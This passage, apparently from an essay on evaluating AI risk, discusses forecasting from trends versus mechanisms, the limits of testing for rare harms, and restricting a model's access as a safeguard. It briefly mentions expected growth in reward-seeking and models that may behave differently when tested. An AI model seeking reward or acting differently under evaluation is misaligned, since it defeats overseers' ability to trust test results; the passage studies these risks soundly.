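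Some forecasts depend less on knowing the mechanism than others. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as developers do more reinforcement learning, a forecast that needs only a trend and a rough idea of its cause. Trends are less useful when conditions change, and Anthropic lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its risk report. Knowing the mechanism can help people judge whether an old pattern will hold in a new setting, as it did with CLIP's response to written labels.

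Predictions based on past behaviour are not enough to rule out rare harm. Testers would need millions of harm-free tests that resembled real use, on a model that behaved the same way when tested. An explanation of the model's behaviour could reduce the number of tests by showing where to look, but the available explanations are too incomplete to show that nothing has been missed. Developers can also limit the damage by restricting what a model can reach, which works even if nobody can predict or explain its behaviour. METR's reviewers relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities, but that will be less reassuring as models improve.
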